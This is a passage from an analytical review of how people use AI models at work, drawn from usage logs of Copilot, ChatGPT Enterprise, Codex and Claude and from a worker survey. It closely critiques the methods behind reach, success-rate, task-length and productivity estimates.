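Counts and colleagues matched their intent categories by hand to the topics in OpenAI's consumer study, then compared Copilot prompts with ChatGPT's work messages. Writing was the largest topic on both. Technical help was somewhat more common on Copilot, at 14 per cent against 10 on ChatGPT. The biggest difference was that Copilot users sought information more often and practical guidance less often, almost the reverse of the pattern on ChatGPT.

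The researchers suggest that this is because Copilot can draw on an organisation's own files, emails and meeting transcripts. About a third of the prompts seeking information on Copilot concerned the user's company, and a personal ChatGPT account normally cannot access such material. This is plausible, but matching the two schemes' categories by hand may also have contributed. A question like "how do I claim travel expenses?" could count as seeking information in one scheme and as practical guidance in the other.

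In a comparison of O\*NET activities, decision-making and data analysis were more common in Copilot, while creative thinking and interpreting information were more common in ChatGPT. The two companies again used different instructions for their classifiers. The ChatGPT data also end in June 2025, eight months before the Copilot sample, so some of the differences may reflect changes over time rather than differences between the products.

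### Differences between occupations

To compare occupations, the researchers had a language model group users by job title. Some of the resulting differences are large, as these percentages of each group's prompts show:

| Occupational group | Information questions | Refining content | Generating content | Programming help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software development and IT | 37 | 17 | 7 | 20 |
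| Engineering and architecture | 39 | 19 | 8 | 10 |
| Legal and compliance | 35 | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| Financial services and analysis | 34 | 28 | 9 | 5 |
| Human resources and administration | 28 | 31 | 12 | 5 |
| Marketing and advertising | 26 | 35 | 15 | 2 |
| Real estate and property management | 30 | 38 | 11 | 0 |

Refining content accounts for at least 17 per cent of prompts in every group, and groups that do more of it tend to ask fewer information questions. Lawyers are a partial exception, with high shares of both. Only a fifth of prompts from software and IT staff concern programming, but this doesn't reliably indicate how much they program with AI, since many use a separate coding assistant. The table gives only shares, so it can't show which group uses Copilot most.

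### Work that is missing from the logs

Counts and colleagues also looked for work that people do in an industry but rarely or never bring to Copilot. For each of three industries, they sampled conversations from five to eleven companies that had adopted Copilot heavily. They then used national employment statistics and O\*NET's data on how often each occupation performs its tasks to estimate what work the industry as a whole involves.

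| Industry | Activities in the industry | Missing from Copilot | Estimated share of work in the missing activities | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 238 | 140 | 36.6% | Negotiating a contract |
| Consulting | 315 | 217 | 46.9% | Assessing what goes into or comes out of production |
| Manufacturing | 295 | 199 | 56.7% | Putting products together |

"Missing" activities seem to include some that came up rarely, because the researchers remove any activity below 0.05 per cent of the total. For the 17,500 conversations from one industry, that threshold is equivalent to about nine conversations. Almost the same number of activities remain in each of the three industries (98, 98 and 96), so consulting has more missing activities than banking simply because its list is longer.

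If the researchers converted O\*NET's frequencies as Tomlinson and colleagues did, the percentages of work reflect how often people perform tasks, not how long they spend on them. That method counts an hourly task 2,080 times a year and an annual task once. Glancing at a gauge every hour would then far outweigh a yearly audit that takes three weeks.

Counts and colleagues interpret the gaps as room for growth. They concede that some physical work may not suit current AI, but argue that much of the missing work in these industries is a candidate for it. They may well be right about some activities, but an activity could be missing for other reasons. Employees may do it face to face, in specialised software, or with AI features inside Word and Excel that the study excludes. The people who do it may also not have Copilot. The estimates cover everyone in the industry, including tellers and assembly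 workers, while the logs cover only those who use the chat.

Negotiation may also be recorded under another label. A banker negotiating a loan agreement might paste in a clause and ask for firmer wording, which the classifier would probably record as editing rather than negotiation.

The researchers apply similar reasoning to activities that appear in the logs but have a smaller share there than in the industry. In banking, for instance, evaluating the quality of data is far less common on Copilot than in the estimates of what bank employees do. But shares must add up to 100 per cent, so if some activities have a larger share on Copilot than in the industry, others must have a smaller one. Editing takes up more than a fifth of Copilot use but very little of the work that O\*NET records, because the database lists it mainly for editors, writers and similar occupations. This lowers the shares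 of other activities, even if people already use Copilot for them as much as they want to.

The forecast of growth also rests on an explicit assumption that Copilot use will move towards the mix of work people do. There is little sign of this so far. Among the activities that appear in the logs, the correlation between an activity's share of user goals and its share of work in the labour market is −0.01, so how much people use Copilot for an activity is almost unrelated to how common that activity is at work. The correlation for assistant actions is only slightly higher (0.17). A better test would be whether the underrepresented activities gain share over time, but the study measured work activities in a single week, and its longer series from 2025 covers only intent.

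## ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex inside organisations

Microsoft's figures for each occupation count only prompts. *How Organizations Use AI*, an August 2026 paper on ChatGPT Enterprise by Chatterji and colleagues, counts people as well as messages. It compares organisations 26 weeks after each one adopted the product, so that differences in how long they had used it would not affect the comparison.

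The worker sample covers 1,764 organisations and 17.4 million messages. A language model assigned each worker a function and seniority level from their job title alone. The task sample is smaller (973 organisations and 8.7 million messages) because data from the task classifier begin on 30 October 2025. Organisations in the task sample had to reach their 26th week between that date and the end of March 2026, so they must have adopted ChatGPT Enterprise between about May and September 2025. Neither sample includes organisations that stopped using the product within six months.

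### Reach and message volume

For each task, the researchers report its reach, which is the percentage of active users who sent at least one message about it during the week, and its share of all messages that week. The reach percentages add up to more than 100 because one person can send messages about several tasks.

Documentation and technical writing ranked near the top both in the share of active users who did it in a given week (more than half) and in its share of messages. Legal and regulatory work, business and market research, and financial and tax questions were among the twelve tasks with the widest reach but accounted for relatively few messages.

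Suppose that in one week, 60 of a firm's 100 active users write documentation with ChatGPT, sending 20 messages each, and 30 ask about a contract or a regulation, sending two each. Documentation then has twice as many users as legal work but 20 times as many messages (1,200 against 60). Anyone looking only at message shares might dismiss legal work as a niche use, even though 30% of users asked a legal question. Message shares from personal ChatGPT accounts can mislead in the same way.

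Reach has its own weakness, because a single wrong label is enough to place someone in the wrong category. If the classifier mistook 1 per cent of other messages for legal work, a person who sent 50 messages on other subjects would have about a 40 per cent chance of being counted as a legal user. Chatterji and colleagues tested the classifier on conversations that people and models had labelled, but did not publish the scores.

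The classifier's 60 categories also seem to suit private life better than office work. The published list includes cooking, beauty and spirituality, but no category for ordinary business reports or work emails. Reports presumably fall under documentation, which may be one reason that category ranks so high.

Industries differed more in how many users did each task than in how messages were divided among tasks. For example, many more users in finance and insurance than elsewhere used ChatGPT for financial and tax tasks, but much the same few tasks took up most of the messages in every industry. The pattern was similar across job functions. Engineers were especially likely to debug code and accountants to ask about tax, but people in all functions also used ChatGPT for documents and messages.

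### Use by function and seniority

At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11 per cent of active users, and executives, founders and partners 9 per cent. Finance, marketing and sales staff each made up 4 to 5 per cent. By seniority, managers and directors were the largest group, at 24 per cent, while early-career workers and trainees made up 7 per cent.

Early-career workers used ChatGPT most intensively, sending eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same organisation. Managers, directors and executives sent fewer than average. According to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026), which announced the results, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives.

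Like other logs, these exclude non-users, so none of the figures is an adoption rate. Managers may be the largest group of users because these organisations have many managers. The missing non-users also affect the message counts. OpenAI contrasts these counts with surveys in which leaders report more AI use than other staff, and concludes that the logs show "the opposite".

Both could be true. Suppose a firm has 10 executives and 100 junior staff. Nine of the executives (90 per cent) use ChatGPT and send 10 messages a week each, while 40 of the junior staff (40 per cent) use it and send 23 each. Junior users then send 13 more messages a week than executive users, even though a larger share of executives use ChatGPT. Averaged over everyone in each group, including non-users, the two are almost level, at 9.0 messages a week per executive and 9.2 per junior employee.

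Different tasks may explain part of the gap in messages. Executives used ChatGPT relatively more for topic overviews, facts and figures, and legal and financial questions, and most of these tasks take few messages.

The seniority labels are also rough. The early-career group includes students, who made up 61 per cent of users at the student and trainee level in the full set of job titles that the model classified. So some of the early-career effect could come from students rather than junior employees. "Assistant professor" was also among the five most common titles at the student and trainee level, which is clearly a mistake. At the next level, the most common title was "associate", but an associate at a law firm may have practised for years. The executive group includes vice presidents, although vice president is a middle rank at many banks.

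### Which organisations adopt

Among US public companies in 2024, the median adopter of ChatGPT Enterprise had 2,934 employees and $2.3 billion in revenue, while the median company without an account had 424 employees and $210 million. Adopters also spent far more on research and development. Some of the companies without an account probably use a competitor's assistant, so this is not a comparison of companies with and without AI.

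The sample also seems unusual compared with official statistics. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on a US Census Bureau survey, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the figure was 50 to 60 per cent. The ChatGPT Enterprise results therefore describe workers at firms that were probably larger and keener on AI than most, and may not apply to small businesses.

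The amount of text that ChatGPT Enterprise generated rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose about fourfold among organisations that had adopted it by June 2025, so existing customers account for roughly half of the growth.

Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* that, among adopters, the researchers found no significant relationship between revenue per employee and how much employees used ChatGPT. Forlini also notes that the revenue figures date from before the employees began using it. They can show whether companies with higher revenue per employee go on to use ChatGPT more, but not whether using it raises revenue.

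### Handing work to Codex

Until March 2026, chat produced the overwhelming majority of the text in these accounts. OpenAI released Codex in April 2025 for software development. Codex is an agent, which means a model with tools that let it open files, run commands and make changes over many steps before it responds. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex use up to 11 June 2026 and compares people with individual accounts, people with organisational accounts (on the Business and Enterprise plans) and OpenAI's own staff.

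The researchers treat ChatGPT as chat and Codex as an agent, but the boundary is not strict. ChatGPT used an outside tool for about 22 per cent of requests, and Codex did so for 60 per cent.

They measured output in tokens, the short fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They also counted how many people used "skills", which are saved instructions for tasks that recur:

| Measure | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
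|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once during a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a skill during a week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

On organisational accounts, about a sixth of the users accounted for nearly two thirds of the output. A similar contrast appears within occupations. Codex produced 88 per cent of engineers' combined output but 27 per cent of the average engineer's, because many engineers did not use it at all. For legal staff, the figures were 18 and 2 per cent.

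Tokens are a poor measure of how much work gets done, though. An agent may retry a failed change several times, and each attempt adds tokens whether or not the result is useful.

### How the tasks differ from chat

Johnston and colleagues estimated the length of Codex tasks by having a language model judge how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of users who made at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35 per cent in December 2025 to 70 per cent by May 2026. The share with at least one request of eight hours or more rose from 2 to 26 per cent.

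This suggests that users are handing over larger tasks, but there are several problems with the evidence:

- The estimates come from a sample of 0.1 per cent of individual accounts, all belonging to people who let OpenAI train its models on their data. Organisational accounts could be quite different.
- A user needs only one long request in a month to count, so the share would rise even if people simply sent more requests of the same kind.
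- The researchers checked the model's estimates on 1,000 competitive programming problems, where they correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people. The model can evidently tell quick problems from slow ones, but these problems are much shorter than a day's work.
- There are no matching estimates for ChatGPT, so the study can't show how much longer Codex tasks are than chat tasks.

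In OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), a summary of the paper, a footnote describes the time thresholds as "directional rather than exact".

The first request in a Codex session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve over an hour of human work. Users seem to hand over the main task first and then ask for smaller corrections.

The evidence on the mix of tasks is better. OpenAI's August 2026 report *Enterprise signals* classified more than 10 million messages from organisations. Writing was the most common use of ChatGPT, while coding and "system or agent operations" together made up nearly 75 per cent of messages to agents. Much of the coding-related work on Codex is something other than writing new code, such as understanding existing programs, testing changes or setting up the computers on which software runs.

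Technical tasks were common even among people in non-technical jobs. Recruiters devoted 32 per cent of their agent messages to system and agent operations, and sales staff 26 per cent. Some of this may be the overhead of using an agent rather than recruitment or sales work, since Johnston and colleagues count configuring Codex itself as a task.

### OpenAI's staff and other organisations

OpenAI's staff gave Codex more varied work than employees elsewhere did. They used it more for research and for business processes such as recruiting and finance, while people in other organisations concentrated more on writing and understanding code. OpenAI's staff also ran more tasks in parallel. During one week in June, nearly 29 per cent of them had five or more agents working simultaneously at least once.

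In January 2026, OpenAI's non-technical departments, such as legal and recruiting, barely used Codex. By early April it produced about 20 per cent of their output tokens, and within another month about 75 per cent. OpenAI predicts that this pattern is "likely to be what the future of work looks like".

Other companies may not adopt Codex as quickly as OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff know the models unusually well and face no limits on how much they use them. The rapid change also coincided with a company effort, which included training sessions, to bring Codex into more kinds of work. The paper describes this effort, though The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* criticises it for not addressing whether OpenAI encouraged its staff to use Codex. The paper does not state whether any manager made use compulsory. The Next Web also objects, with more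 justification, that all the figures come from the company that sells Codex and do not show whether the quality of work improved.

Codex use outside OpenAI has grown fast, but often from a very low level. OpenAI reports that the number of legal staff using Codex each week on enterprise accounts grew 108-fold from February 2026, compared with fivefold for engineers. In June, Codex produced only about 2 per cent of the average legal user's output on organisational accounts.

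Usage also varies widely between organisations. In June, the top tenth of enterprise customers by output tokens per active user generated 8.3 times as many per user as customers in the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. OpenAI describes this as a widening gap between "frontier" and typical firms. But it ranks customers again each month, so the firms at the top in June may not be the ones that led in January.

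### What chat logs miss

Programming's share of chat fell on both ChatGPT and Copilot, perhaps because programmers had moved to coding agents. The Codex data make this explanation more plausible for organisations, where agents now produce most of engineers' output. It is less plausible for personal accounts, since fewer than 1 per cent of active users had used Codex in the previous four weeks, but that group probably includes many of the people who used to send ChatGPT the most programming questions.

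Delegation also makes message counts harder to interpret. An analyst who uses chat to help clean up a spreadsheet might send ten messages. If the analyst gives the whole job to an agent, they might send only one, although the AI does more of the work. Johnston and colleagues suggest that researchers may also need to track measures such as task complexity, how long agents run and how many run at once.

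Chat logs are still a reasonable guide to what most office workers ask of AI, because about 83 per cent of active users on organisational accounts had not used Codex in the four weeks to 11 June. They are a much worse guide to the work of the heaviest users, particularly in software. Chat and Codex use are also becoming harder to separate by product. OpenAI has since launched ChatGPT Work, which applies Codex's abilities to other apps and files, and has put both ChatGPT Work and Codex in the ChatGPT desktop app.

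## Claude: ways of collaborating, success and task length

Since early 2025, Anthropic has tried to measure how much work users hand over to Claude and how much they stay involved. It publishes the results in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began with Handa and colleagues' study of Claude conversations. Another report followed that September (Anthropic, 2025). In January, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) added measures of success and task length. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), published in March, compares new users with experienced ones, and Anthropic's June report examines what conversations produce.

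The later reports cover API traffic as well as chat. Companies use the API to connect their own software to Claude. The reports also include traffic from two agents, Claude Code for programming and Cowork for other kinds of work.

| Period of the data | What the sample contains | Claude models in use |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | Chat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus |
| August 2025 | Chat and API | Claude 4 models |
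| 13 to 20 November 2025 | One million chats and one million API records | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 5 to 12 February 2026 | One million chats and one million API records | Several, including Opus 4.5 and the new Opus 4.6 |
| April and May 2026 | Continuous sample of chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API | Opus models in 10% of chat and Cowork conversations and 54% of Claude Code sessions |

The chats come from personal accounts, so many are for coursework or personal matters. In November 2025, 46 per cent were for work, 19 per cent for coursework and 35 per cent for personal matters. By February, coursework had fallen to 12 per cent, partly because of student holidays, and personal use had risen to 42 per cent.

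### Augmentation and automation

Handa and colleagues sorted conversations into five patterns and classed each pattern as automation or augmentation. In automation, Claude carries out the task with little involvement from the user. In augmentation, the user works with Claude on the task or learns from Claude.

| Pattern | Group | How the conversation runs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over the whole task | Put a technical document into a standard format |
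| Feedback loop | Automation | The user reports back what happened until the task is done | Fix a script, then fix the next error it produces |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | The user and Claude refine the work together | Draft a marketing strategy, then add concrete targets |
| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for information or an explanation | Explain how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks Claude to check the user's own work | Look for mistakes in a database query |

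The boundary between automation and augmentation is blurry. In the first study, nearly all feedback loops were programming conversations in which users pasted in one error message after another. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic illustrates a feedback loop with "edit this email…make it more casual". That is hard to tell apart from task iteration, which counts as augmentation.

In January 2025, 56 per cent of chats were augmentation and 41 per cent automation, and a few fitted neither group. By August automation was slightly ahead, at about 49 per cent against 47. Appel and colleagues found that augmentation led again in November, at 52 per cent against 45, and rose slightly further in February 2026. Directive conversations account for most of the swing, rising from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 39 per cent in August, then falling to 32 per cent in November.

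Changes this small could have several causes other than users' habits. Between the August and November samples, Anthropic switched its classifier model from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, and it had already found that different models label conversations somewhat differently. It also added memory and file creation to the product. February's increase in augmentation came from validation and learning. Since learning covers any request for information, augmentation can rise because more people ask casual questions, even if no one collaborates more closely with Claude on their work.

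API traffic looks very different. In November about three quarters of API records were classified as automation, and 74 per cent were for work. Typical uses included sorting emails into categories, processing invoices and writing personalised sales emails. However, each API record holds only one prompt and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer session, so a classifier will find little back-and-forth in it.

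Automation's share of API traffic fell sharply by February, according to Anthropic's March report. By then Claude Code accounted for a large part of that traffic, and it splits one piece of work into many small API calls. The fall may therefore reflect a change in the makeup of API traffic more than a change in how companies automate.

### Questions about each transcript

The five patterns do not show how hard a task was or whether it went well. For that, Appel and colleagues had Claude read each transcript and answer a fixed set of questions, which they group under five headings:

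| Heading | What Claude estimates | Average for chat, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | How long a competent professional would need without AI | 3.1 hours |
| | How long the user took with Claude | 15 minutes |
| | Whether the conversation covers several tasks | 9% do |
| Skill | Whether the user could have done the task alone | 88% could |
| | Years of education needed to understand the prompt and the response | 12.2 for each |
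| Autonomy | How much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5 | 3.4 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46%, 19% and 35% |

Autonomy is different from automation. A user who asks for a paragraph in French hands over the whole task, so the conversation counts as automation. But the autonomy score is low because Claude has few decisions to make.

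The researchers tested the questions on chat by comparing Claude's answers with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts from users who had given Anthropic permission to read them by sending feedback. For API traffic, they used internal and synthetic examples. They revised or dropped questions that performed badly. For success, a simple question matched the human ratings better than an elaborate one. They claim only that the answers are "directionally accurate". A group of tasks with a higher success score has probably gone better than one with a lower score, but the 67 per cent is not an exact rate.

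Like Microsoft's completion labels, Claude's verdicts and the human ratings are both based only on the transcript, so agreement between them does not show that the work was correct. Claude is also grading its own work. If it missed a mistake in a contract the first time, it may well miss it again when it reads the transcript.

The success rate depends heavily on how strict the definition is. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions in which people in software occupations produced code, a classifier judged 89 per cent at least partly successful. Only 34 per cent reached "verified success", which requires both a verdict of success and firm evidence, such as a passed test, a saved change to the program or explicit confirmation from the user. This stricter measure misses some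 successful sessions, because good work often leaves no such evidence.

Outsiders have had little chance to check any of this. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, who objects that "there is no independent source to corroborate" what AI companies publish about use. In a pilot in spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study their own questions using about 250,000 conversations each. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The Stanford team found that people set the direction in nearly three quarters of conversations while Claude assisted, so even users who delegate a task often seem to stay in charge of it.

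The pilot let outside researchers set the questions, but Claude answered them, and the researchers could not read the private conversations to check its answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that Claude will make a judgement about every conversation if the question requires one, even when the text contains little evidence for it. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford team's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading categories.

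### Success and the length of the task

In November 2025 Claude judged 78 per cent of conversations about managing personal life successful, compared with 61 per cent of those about developing software. Longer tasks tended to succeed less often. For the January report, Anthropic (2026) plotted the success rates of O\*NET tasks against the time that Claude thought a person would need for them. In API traffic, the success rate fell from around 60 per cent for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45 per cent for tasks of five hours or more. A straight line through the data crosses 50 per cent at 3.5 hours. In chat, the success rate fell much more slowly, and the line would reach 50 per cent at about 19 hours.

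Anthropic compares these figures with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. On METR's software tasks, the horizon was about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic names as the main model in the November sample, and about five hours for Opus 4.5, which came out just after the sample ended.

The API figure falls between METR's two, but this is weak confirmation because the methods differ so much. METR gives each model a fixed set of tasks, whereas users choose which tasks to give Claude. Suppose a company has 100 jobs that would each take a person eight hours, and Claude could do 30 of them. A benchmark of all 100 would give a success rate of 30 per cent. Employees who know Claude's limits might give it only 40 of the jobs, including 28 that it can do, and the success rate in the logs would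 be 70 per cent.

Users can also correct Claude along the way. Suppose a report takes eight steps and Claude gets each one right 90 per cent of the time. Working alone, it would complete all eight without a mistake about 43 per cent of the time (0.9⁸). If the user catches and fixes half the mistakes, each step is right 95 per cent of the time and the whole report about 66 per cent of the time. Anthropic suggests that such corrections are why long tasks go better in chat than in the API. Another possible reason is that an API record may capture only one step of an unfinished job, which Claude could mark as a failure.

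Users' choices also make success rates a poor measure of progress. When a better model is released, people may give it harder versions of the same tasks, so the success rate can stay flat.

The chat figure of 19 hours needs particular caution because it comes from extending the line. Each point on the graph is also an average over many O\*NET tasks of similar length, so the line compares different kinds of work and does not show what happens when the same work gets longer. Claude estimated both the task lengths and the success rates. The result is better evidence that success in chat depends only weakly on task length than that Claude can handle half of all 19-hour jobs.

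### Why experienced users succeed more often

Anthropic's March report divides users into those who signed up at least six months before the February 2026 sample and those who signed up later. Conversations by the longer-standing users were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, again by Claude's own assessment. These users also brought more work to Claude, refined it with Claude more often, and were less likely to hand over a task in a single instruction.

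Experienced users may have learned to use Claude better with practice, or they may bring tasks at which Claude does well. To test this, Anthropic compared users within the same narrow kind of task, such as corporate financial analysis. The gap shrank to about 3 points, or about 4 when Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work. Choice of task therefore explains some of the gap but apparently not all of it.

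These comparisons cannot rule out differences between the people. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. People who got poor results may also have left, and the sample contains only those who stayed. Suppose 100 people sign up, and half of them succeed in 80 per cent of their conversations and half in 60 per cent, for an average of 70. If 40 of the first group and 20 of the second are still using Claude six months later, the average among those who remain is about 73 per cent, even though nobody has improved. That increase of about 3 percentage points is about as large as the difference Anthropic found within tasks.

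Following the same people over time would better separate learning from selection. Microsoft's study of Bing Copilot tracked the kinds of requests people made this way, and found that individuals' requests changed much less than the totals. It did not measure whether those people became more successful, so learning is still a reasonable explanation of the Claude result. The March data cannot show how much learning contributes.

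A user's knowledge of the subject may matter as much as their skill with the tool. In the Claude Code study, Anthropic had Claude rate each user's apparent expertise in the task. An accountant who had never programmed but knew exactly which rules a script must enforce would count as an expert. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people rated intermediate or higher. The comparison controls for the kind of work, its estimated value, its subject, the month and whether the user works in software.

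The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript, though, and the expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user. A competent person could therefore look like a novice because the session went badly. Occupation made less difference than expertise. Among sessions that produced code, people outside software reached verified success 29 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points below those in software.

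### What conversations produce

For the June 2026 report, Anthropic added a classifier that labels the main output of each conversation, which it calls an artifact, using more than 30 categories. Anthropic found an artifact in 93 per cent of chat and Cowork conversations, counting explanations and advice as artifacts. Such conversational outputs made up about a third of the total, written products such as documents and presentations another third, and code and other technical work about a sixth.

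Work conversations produced more documents than conversations in general:

| Output | Share of work conversations | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and reports | 20% | 15% |
| Explanations | 9% | 17% |

Email drafts made up another 7 per cent of work conversations, and analyses and summaries 6 per cent. Some outputs, such as database queries (82 per cent) and marketing content (80 per cent), were mostly for work. Translations were about as likely to be personal as professional.

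The June report mostly combines Cowork with chat, so these figures do not show how people use Cowork specifically. On the five-point scale, users gave Claude 0.37 points more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork combined, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of task. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. Stronger models do not fully explain the difference in autonomy, because a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet models.

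Users were generally at least as involved when Claude produced more output. Anthropic matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to occupations and compared the best-paid third with the worst-paid third. In the best-paid group, Claude wrote about a third more per turn, and users took about one and a half times as many turns.

### Linking usage to a survey

Anthropic also began surveying users in April 2026 and linked their answers to a sample of their sessions from mid-May to early June. The linked sample covers about 9,700 people, each with at least five sessions. About 30 per cent worked in computing and mathematical occupations, 23 per cent worked in management, and only 12 per cent were women. The sample therefore represents regular Claude users far better than it represents the workforce.

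Management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions, even though managers were nearly a quarter of respondents. Anthropic attributes this to managers using Claude for tasks other than managing.

Most respondents reported that AI had improved the speed (86 per cent), scope (82 per cent) and quality (69 per cent) of their work. People with a higher share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their job and were more optimistic about its effect on their pay and chances of finding work.

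Enthusiasm could explain this, since people who like AI may both delegate more and expect more from it. The pattern hardly changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm. Heavy delegators were about as likely as others to report that they learn more with AI, though people may not notice their own loss of skill.

### Estimates of time saved

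Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate, from 100,000 chats, how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long it took with Claude. The tasks would have taken about 1.4 hours on average, and Claude reduced that time by about 80 per cent. Estimated savings ranged from 20 per cent for checking diagnostic images to about 95 per cent for compiling information from reports.

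Anthropic tested the first of the two estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude saw only each task's title and description. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking by length. The developers' own estimates, made with full knowledge of the project, had a correlation of only 0.50. Claude tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. This supports using the estimates to compare software tasks with one another, but the test did not cover legal or teaching tasks, or the time people spend when they use Claude.

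The second estimate is weaker because it leaves out checking and rewriting outside the chat, and work that continues in a later conversation is counted separately. In one example, users spent 11 minutes on curriculum development that Claude estimated would otherwise take 4.5 hours, a saving of 96 per cent. If a teacher then spent an hour checking and adapting the material, the saving would fall to 74 per cent. If the material were unusable, there might be no saving.

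Controlled trials have usually found smaller effects. Anthropic cites savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 per cent in different settings, and one trial in which AI made people slower. Rework may explain the gap, but so may the older models used in some of these trials.

Trials have also become harder to run. In a February 2026 update on its trial, METR (2026) reports that more software developers now refuse to take part because they do not want to work without AI, which probably makes the measured benefit too small. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

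A week before that update, METR (2026) published a transcript-based estimate of time savings for seven of its own technical staff, and explained why the estimate was probably too high. Transcripts leave out the tasks people do without AI. The method also compares each person with a typical experienced engineer, but people mostly do work they specialise in and would finish it faster than that engineer. METR had also checked the model's estimates against only 34 known times.

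Anthropic nevertheless uses the time savings to estimate how much AI could raise labour productivity across the US economy. For each task, it takes the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with AI, which is about 1.61 for a saving of 80 per cent. It multiplies this by the task's share of working time in an occupation and by that occupation's share of all US wages. Adding up the results and spreading them over ten years gives an extra 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The estimate assumes that the whole economy adopts AI within the decade and that the models never improve.

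In the January report, Anthropic multiplied each task's time saving by its success rate, which lowered the estimate to 1.2 points a year using data from chat and 1.0 using data from the API. The adjustment treats a failed conversation as saving no time, but a failure can also waste time, particularly if the user does not notice it straight away. The figures fell further, to 0.8 and 0.6 in one version of the calculation, when Anthropic assumed that the tasks within a job depend on one another, so that the slow ones hold back the rest.

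The estimate also depends on how Anthropic handles rare tasks. It includes only tasks that appear at least 200 times in a million conversations. Lowering that threshold to 15 would raise the original estimate from 1.8 points to about 5.

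## Do the logs agree with what workers say they do?

Estimates like Anthropic's depend on matching each conversation to the right task, but logs rarely show what the user was trying to do. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed workers and compared their answers with logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The four economists work at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Vanderbilt University and Harvard. David Deming, one of the four, also worked on OpenAI's consumer study.

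### How the survey worked

The answers come from the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64. Bick and colleagues used four waves, from August and November 2025 and February and May 2026. Each had about 5,000 respondents, roughly three quarters of them in work. The questions about tasks had four steps:

1. Workers typed in their job title, and software helped match it to an official occupation.
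2. They saw the ten O\*NET activities with the highest importance scores for that occupation.
3. They ticked the activities they personally performed, 4.7 on average.
4. Those who used generative AI in their job then ticked the activities for which they used it regularly.

The survey includes people who do not use AI, so it gives adoption rates. In May 2026, 45 per cent of workers used generative AI for their job. Over the four waves, the tasks with the highest adoption rates were reading documents to gather technical information and preparing research reports, both at 61 per cent.

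The researchers describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". More than 80 per cent of occupations and 40 per cent of tasks had adoption rates above 20 per cent, but fewer than 3 per cent of tasks had rates above 50 per cent. People doing the same task often differed in whether they used AI for it. The task explained about 11 per cent of the variation in use, and adding the identity of the worker raised this to 44 per cent. Age, sex, race and education explained very little. Some of the difference between workers could come from how people fill in surveys, since someone who ticks every box looks like a consistent AI user.

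### Why a chat share is not an adoption rate

Bick and colleagues break down the number of chats about a task into three factors: how much of all work the task makes up, how often people use AI for it, and how many chats each use takes. Dividing by the total number of chats gives the chat share:

chat share = (share of all work × adoption rate × chats per instance) ÷ total chats

Suppose an economy has 1,000 instances of work, and workers use AI for only two tasks:

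| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all work | 10% (100 instances) | 20% (200 instances) |
| Adoption rate | 50% | 25% |
| Instances done with AI | 50 | 50 |
| Chats per instance | 2 | 6 |
| Chats | 100 | 300 |
| Chat share | 25% | 75% |

AI helps with the same number of instances of tasks A and B, but B's share of chats is three times as large. Workers are twice as likely to use AI for A, yet someone who took chat shares for adoption rates would conclude that AI was far more popular for B.

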